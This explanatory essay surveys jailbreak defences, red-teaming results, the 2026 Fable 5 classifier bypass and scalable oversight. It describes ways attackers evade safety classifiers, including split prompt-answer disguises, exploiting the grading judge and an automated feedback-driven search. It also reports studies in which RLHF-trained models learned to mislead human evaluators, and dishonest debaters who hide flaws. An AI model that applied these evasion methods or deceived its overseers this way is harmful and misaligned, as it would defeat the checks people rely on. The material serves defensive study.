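Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of that interval. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful person got six across all their reports.

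Partial success helps an attacker less than it may seem, because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step, matching the best red-teamer's six out of ten. The chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. However, the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a patient attacker could repeatedly retry the steps that failed.

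An LLM judge graded the answers, and the attackers found its weaknesses too. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that gained marks simply by including so much. Those reports probably make the classifiers look weaker than they were.

The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impossible to deploy. The same paper reports that a later version refused an extra 0.38% of traffic, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and needed 23.7% more computation. That version used a smaller underlying model, and its rules covered only chemical weapons.

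The team tested this cheaper version with an automated set of jailbreaks, including 5,681 of kinds it hadn't been trained on. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers also beat a general model prompted to do the same job, with fewer unnecessary refusals and a lower cost. Some of these attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but no attacker adjusted them in response to the results. The 2025 paper therefore describes one version that resisted determined people and another that was practical to run, but it doesn't show that a single version could do both.

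Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in early 2025. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report that participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Only four of them got harmful answers to all eight questions, and one of those four had a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the whole exchange

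The two-classifier design had a structural weakness because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer. An attack could succeed if the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this, although the disguises also made the model's answers worse. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive much worse advice than an honest user would, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could do less damage.

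The team fixed the weakness with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the answer alongside the prompt every few tokens as the model writes. This needed no new training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. However, it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model had to read all the answers.

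To bring the cost down, the team put a smaller classifier in front. It costs about a third as much to run as the main one, reads everything, and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

Newer underlying models and better engineering saved more compute, bringing the total to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. The small classifier now accounted for 77% of that total (0.33 out of 0.43), so it was the obvious part to replace.

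The replacement was a linear probe on Claude's activations. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training it was harder, because each label applied to a whole exchange and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score during the harmless opening.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position in the exchange by its own averaged score:

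L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z_t), with w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged score at position t, y is the label for the whole exchange, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and the sum under the fraction runs over every position k.

Suppose a probe scores the three positions of a harmful exchange −4, −4 and 3, correctly treating the opening as harmless and the end as harmful. A plain average of the penalties would be 2.7, nearly all of it for the opening. With the weights, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight and the penalty falls to 0.06. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the weights would raise the penalty from 1.0 to 3.0, because the false alarm at the end would dominate. The weights therefore allow the probe to give low scores until something harmful appears, but penalise a false alarm heavily.

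In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, almost as few as against the main classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the main classifier's. This is encouraging because the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to fail on the same answers. But the attackers in those exchanges were targeting other systems, so the test doesn't show how well the probe resists someone trying to fool it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

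In the final system, the probe takes over the screening. For each exchange that it passes on, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

An attacker can get through by keeping the probe's score low from the start, or by keeping this combined score below the threshold.

### One failure against thirteen

Red-teamers attacked all four designs, including a rebuilt version of the old one. A serious failure again means a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results with 95% intervals added.

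| System | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
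| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. If serious failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a single observed failure, the lower end of the interval is the average μ at which one or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the average at which one or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

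1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025

e^(−μ) · (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

Dividing by 198 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand queries. For 13 failures, the same method gives averages of 6.9 to 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

The final system's measured rate is about a quarter of the old one's, but the two intervals overlap over most of their length. The true rates could be equal, or the final system could be more than a hundred times better. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is useful. The final system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries and had one of their 14 failures. If the systems were equally easy to break, the chance of it having at most one failure would be about 15%. This is suggestive but not strong evidence of an improvement. Another 100,000 queries without a second failure would have brought that chance just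 below 5%.

The most prominent claim for the new system is that nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, but the statistical support for this is weaker. In four of the old system's 13 failures, it answered all eight questions. If the final system were just as vulnerable, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.78⁴) of all four occurring in the old system's 78% share of the queries.

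These calculations treat the queries as interchangeable, but one skilled person may send thousands of them and account for several failures, so the real uncertainty is larger. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with marking guides. Most of those changes should have helped the attackers, in which case the table understates the improvement.

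Large numbers of attempts also make a classifier look more effective than it was. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the 2025 red-teaming prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced an answer that counted as harmful, so most of the prompts would have failed without a classifier. Safety training lowered that rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

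Cunningham and colleagues report that in 569,000 queries, no participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The best reason for caution, given in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system adds a probe and has a better measured rate, but its clean record comes from the same kind of programme and about a third as many queries.

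The savings are much clearer. The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the old one, and Anthropic puts its cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall can't be due to the new design, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The 0.38% figure came from a small sample and a different set of rules. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones did.

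### Why other detectors fell so easily

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time. This does not necessarily contradict the one failure in 198,000 attempts, because Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12. Four of the 12 were detectors, and at least three of those were much simpler than Constitutional Classifiers. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The test was also more generous to the attacker, because the automated search received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, whereas an ordinary Claude user sees only whether the model refused.

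The detectors also screened for prompt injections, many of which resemble ordinary instructions. Catching more of them would have meant flagging a lot of legitimate text. A request for help with a nerve agent is easier to distinguish from normal traffic, and a developer can be strict about it because few people have an innocent reason to ask.

Hiding the score would not have protected those detectors, though. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited feedback, produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Stacking several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

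Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed collections of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a defence that retrains the model itself, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. They argue that training gives real protection only when it keeps searching for new attacks on the current version of the model, as adversarial training does for images. Sharma and colleagues trained Constitutional Classifiers on attacks that came largely from descriptions of known jailbreaks. If Nasr and colleagues are right, these classifiers should also be vulnerable to a strong enough search, even if they are much harder to break.

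Detectors can look much better against fixed attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran nine published jailbreak methods on five open models and found that at least one safety filter could catch nearly all of them. PromptGuard flagged at least 94% of the attack prompts in 43 of the 45 combinations of method and model. Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and apparently different versions of PromptGuard, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because Nasr and colleagues' attacks adapted to the filter. Xin and colleagues' result is still useful because many real attackers copy a jailbreak they found online.

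### An automated attack, and watching accounts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced in February 2026 that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330, using accounts that were exempt from bans.

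The attack probably wasn't run against the final system in the table. On 27 November 2025, Davies and colleagues, working for AISI, tested the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse. The trial of Cunningham and colleagues' final system on the same model's traffic began on 1 December, as a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally runs alongside the existing one without blocking anyone. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence against an earlier version but only indirect evidence about the final one.

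The query count is close to the 695,000 that human red-teamers sent to the old system, where they found four jailbreaks that got every question answered. The automated search was no more efficient per query than people, but each query cost about a twentieth of a cent. The $330 excludes months of research, and AISI says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. The result shows that hiding the score is not enough to stop a skilled team, which could then package the attack for others to use. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with less time, and the result doesn't show that they fail at that job.

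AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can fix the problem, because the attack is a general way of searching for a classifier's mistakes. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. Someone searching for a jailbreak triggers a very large number of flags. A classifier that judges each exchange separately blocks those attempts but doesn't take them into account when it judges the next one.

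Counting flags per account makes an attacker's search much easier to spot. If a harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, an ordinary user with 1,000 exchanges would get 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is less than one in a billion. An attacker whose attempts are flagged half the time would reach ten flags after about 20 queries. If the operator closed each account at that point, a search of 660,000 queries would need about 33,000 accounts.

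Cunningham and colleagues used a similar signal. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the red-teaming programme for other purposes. That threshold is about a hundred times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

False positives don't fall on users at random, although the calculation assumes they do. A toxicologist or chemistry teacher may trigger dozens of flags in honest work, and an automatic ban would hit those users hardest. An operator could have a person review such accounts before closing them, though that costs money and gives the attacker more time. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so the operator has to look for similar messages from different users. Spam filters already use sending histories in much the same way.

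Batch monitoring protects best while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. AISI's jailbreaks worked on questions that weren't used to develop them, so someone could buy a finished jailbreak, use it from a new account and trigger few flags. The operator would then have to find and block the jailbreak. AISI reports that the attack also defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures.

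### How long an expert needs

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the older system took 10 minutes of expert time, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The newer one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and those jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's.

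Two systems are too few to show a trend, and AISI doesn't name them. Its other results show that safeguards vary greatly even among recent models. Some can be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and a model that takes hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons may be quick to jailbreak on other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking different companies' latest models takes from about 30 minutes to five hours.

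AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in a public red-teaming contest. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards. That effort achieves much less for models whose weights are public, because users can switch off any separate classifier.

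## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most powerful models after a failure in the company's safeguards against cyber attacks. Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks. The failure was much smaller than the universal jailbreaks that red-teamers had been looking for. Most of the later argument was about whether it mattered, and some experts denied that it was a failure.

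### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests and answers that could help with a cyber attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, AISI and others had red-teamed those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

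Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

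Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

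At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

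Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the bypass obtained

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She said in an interview, which Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. According to her account for Luta Security, the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the fixes into test scripts by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

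Moussouris thought that Fable had done what defenders need it to do, and that any attempt to stop it from doing this would only make it worse at defence. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

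This is good evidence that the output was harmless, though it comes from the company under suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because flaws that are already known or were planted for a test are probably easier to find than the ones Mythos is considered dangerous for finding. A better test would try the same technique on code whose flaws only Mythos can find, but Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include such a test.

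The government treated the bypass as a sign of what might get through next. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, later told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

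The bypass may not have been the government's only reason. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

*The Once and Future Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that there had been no jailbreak, but that the government does need the power to have a model like Fable taken offline.

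### Four labels for cyber requests

After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
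| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same work can help both attackers and defenders. A company may hire someone to break into its network and report the weak points, and a criminal may use the same commands on the same network. The hired tester has the owner's permission, but a classifier that reads only the text can't check this, because anyone can claim to have it.

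Better training can't help a classifier tell attackers from legitimate users when they send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people send identical requests and ten of them are attackers. A classifier that receives only the request must treat them all alike, so it either wrongly blocks 990 people or lets ten attackers through. To do better, the operator needs information from outside the text, such as proof of who the user is. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos 5 by choosing which organisations could use it.

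The boundary between high-risk and low-risk work also depends on what other models can do. The correct label for the same request to find flaws can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

Amazon's test included tasks from several of these risk categories. Fixing known flaws is benign, finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk, and writing an exploit is high-risk. The single exploit demonstration is therefore hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the technique involved only routine defensive work.

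### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

Suppose that clearly harmful requests score 0.8 or more and the classifier blocks everything above 0.5, which leaves a margin from 0.5 to 0.8. A disguise that lowers any score by 0.2 gets a probably harmless request at 0.6 past the classifier. A harmful request at 0.9 falls only to 0.7, which is within the margin, so the classifier still blocks it as intended.

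But someone who sees only the first request get through can't tell how strong the disguise is. It must have lowered the score by at least 0.1, but it could have lowered it by 0.5, and then the harmful request would pass too. A bypass inside the margin is reassuring only if the same technique has failed on clearly harmful requests. Red-teaming before release made a very strong disguise less likely, but the testers had either missed this one or not thought it worth reporting.

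### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

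The 99% figure covers one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. KataGo also resisted the attacks it had trained on, then lost to variations of them. Anthropic didn't report how many attempts it tested, or whether anyone had adapted the technique to the new classifier. An attacker can retry, and if the classifier independently missed 1% of attempts, 69 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

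Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a company notice saying that some coding and debugging requests would go to Opus 4.8 in the near term. This is less disruptive for users than a refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model.

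By Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so it seems odd to send blocked requests there. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier inconvenienced users and barely hindered attackers. It was justified as a security measure only if the technique could have gone further than Amazon's examples did. It may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic as a way to get the controls lifted, though Fox Business reported that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded the officials.

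Later outside tests suggest that Fable resists common attacks well. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber security or chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

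FAR.AI calls this a minimum standard, and passing it doesn't make a model secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. The count of universal jailbreaks also leaves out narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

### Rating a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was. In July Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. The scoring gives CJS-0 to any bypass that adds nothing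 to existing tools, however easy it is to use.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors score each of four measures from 0 to 3, and the combined result runs from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

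Take an invented bypass that lets a novice use a guarded model to find flaws in one particular program, as well as the model could with no safeguards. The researcher who discovered it had to spend heavily on computing. The Forum's descriptions suggest these scores:

| Situation | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher knows the bypass | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
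| Someone posts it online | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A free model can now find the same flaws | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The classifier makes the same mistake in all three situations. The first and last totals are equal, but the last bypass no longer counts as serious because its capability gain is zero. Anthropic gives a similar example using Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. A bypass that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

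If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would also score zero. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is sensible, but Anthropic proposed this scale just after a dispute in which the scale would have helped its case. Someone independent should therefore measure the capability gain, on hard targets as well as on the examples in the original report.

### Counting bypasses or weighing harm

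Kumari reports that Microsoft also favours judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. This choice can reverse how classifiers rank, because the one with fewer bypasses may still allow more harm.

Suppose two classifiers each face 900 disguised low-risk requests and 100 disguised high-risk ones. The first misses 10% of the low-risk requests and 0.1% of the high-risk ones, while the second misses 2% and 1%. On average, the first lets about 90 requests through and the second lets 19 through, so the second looks almost five times better. But if a high-risk miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a low-risk one, the first classifier's misses do as much harm as 190 low-risk misses and the second's as much as 1,018, so the first is more than five times better.

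A government that recalled models after any bypass would push developers towards the second classifier. It would also discourage wide safety margins, because blocking more borderline requests gives people more bypasses to report. Harm is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to recall a model.

Measuring harm gives poor early warning, though. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and a developer rarely sees what an attacker does with an answer. A small bypass may be the first sign of a larger one, so developers still need to count bypasses in each category and test every new technique on the most dangerous requests.

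Measuring harm against existing tools also makes each company's severity scores depend on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find. If a model that easy to jailbreak counts as an existing tool, its weak safeguards lower the severity score of bypasses at every other company, even though attackers can do as much damage as before.

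## Judging work the judge cannot check

Experts can usually tell whether an answer would help with a cyber attack, so they can check a classifier's verdict on it. Developers also need verdicts on work that no available judge can fully check, such as a very long proof or a large change to a program. The judge is then weaker than the model it judges, and it can miss errors in the parts it can't check.

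Suppose 100 wrong answers contain one error each, and a judge can check 80% of any answer. If the errors fall at random, the judge catches 80 of the wrong answers and passes 20. A model trained on these verdicts gets no reward for the 80 and full reward for the 20, so it learns to write more answers like the 20. The judge can still check 80% of any answer, but it could end up passing nearly every wrong answer it sees.

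### People misled by a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when the judges are people. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) They gave small language models two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

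The team trained the models on rewards that imitated human verdicts. For reading, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general comparisons of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests.

35 people judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They weren't told which work came from before training and which from after, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. The team took its ground truth for the reading answers from readers with no time limit, and for the programs from a much larger set of tests for each one.

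Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. The evaluators also became worse judges:

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
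| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The last column shows miss rates, which Wen and colleagues call false positive rates because they count approval as the positive verdict. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, though the models had never seen those tests.

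The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort. Yet between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward. The flaws in the reward seem to be the cause, because models trained on the correct labels became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. These evaluators had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which would take most people about 15. The result is good evidence about people who can't check everything, but we can't infer much from the exact percentages about careful reviewers or today's much stronger models.

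### Letting two models argue

Debate tries to help a weak judge by giving the model an opponent. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way:

1. One model answers a question.
2. A second model argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The two take turns, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

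*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a piece of software, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent disputes one step that relies on a library, saying that the version in use differs from the documentation. A person can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

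Debate can be efficient because each round narrows the dispute. If a calculation has T steps and each round halves the disputed part, the debaters reach a single step after log₂ T rounds. For a million steps, that takes 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle much harder problems through debate than it could solve alone, but they assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

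Prover-verifier training gives the judge practice at spotting wrong solutions, rather than an opponent's arguments to weigh. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to problems whose answers are known, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in an honest role, where it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a dishonest role, where it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Developers retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process.

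*Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the idea to a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues. Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 to make their answers easier to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups their method with debate, because both use competition to bring out information a weaker judge might miss. The method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers and has the same main uncertainty, which is whether the verifier will recognise kinds of error that the prover didn't produce in training. Training also requires known answers, so using the method on problems beyond human ability means trusting what the verifier learned on easier ones.

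### Where weaker judges have gained

In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. The experiment tested whether people can benefit from a flawed model's help, which is easier than judging a model that is being trained on their approval.

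Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, report that debate experiments from 2024 also found gains in judges' accuracy. In their own debates, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge chose between them without seeing the source text. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. On the fourth set, which had yes-or-no questions, more capable judges did hardly any better. These results compare judges with each other, so they don't show how much the debate itself helped.

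Experimental evidence has accumulated slowly since then. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their paper in July 2026, they still described some positive signs on standard question sets, citing experiments from 2023 and 2024. They leave training language models with their own method to future work. DeepSeek's proof verifier is still the strongest recent result for a learned judge of difficult work.

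### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater can win dishonestly by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up unplanned in debate experiments.

Her example is a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

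In an ordinary debate, the honest opponent has to choose a range to challenge, and has a one in ten chance of choosing the one that contains the error. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten more, and the opponent has to choose again. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has chosen correctly every time is one in a million. The judge will therefore almost always see a true claim at the end and side with the dishonest debater.

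An earlier method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by making debaters write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so the debate would save little effort.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer. Apart from a scaling factor, the prover's reward in the last round is

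reward = b × (outcome − p)

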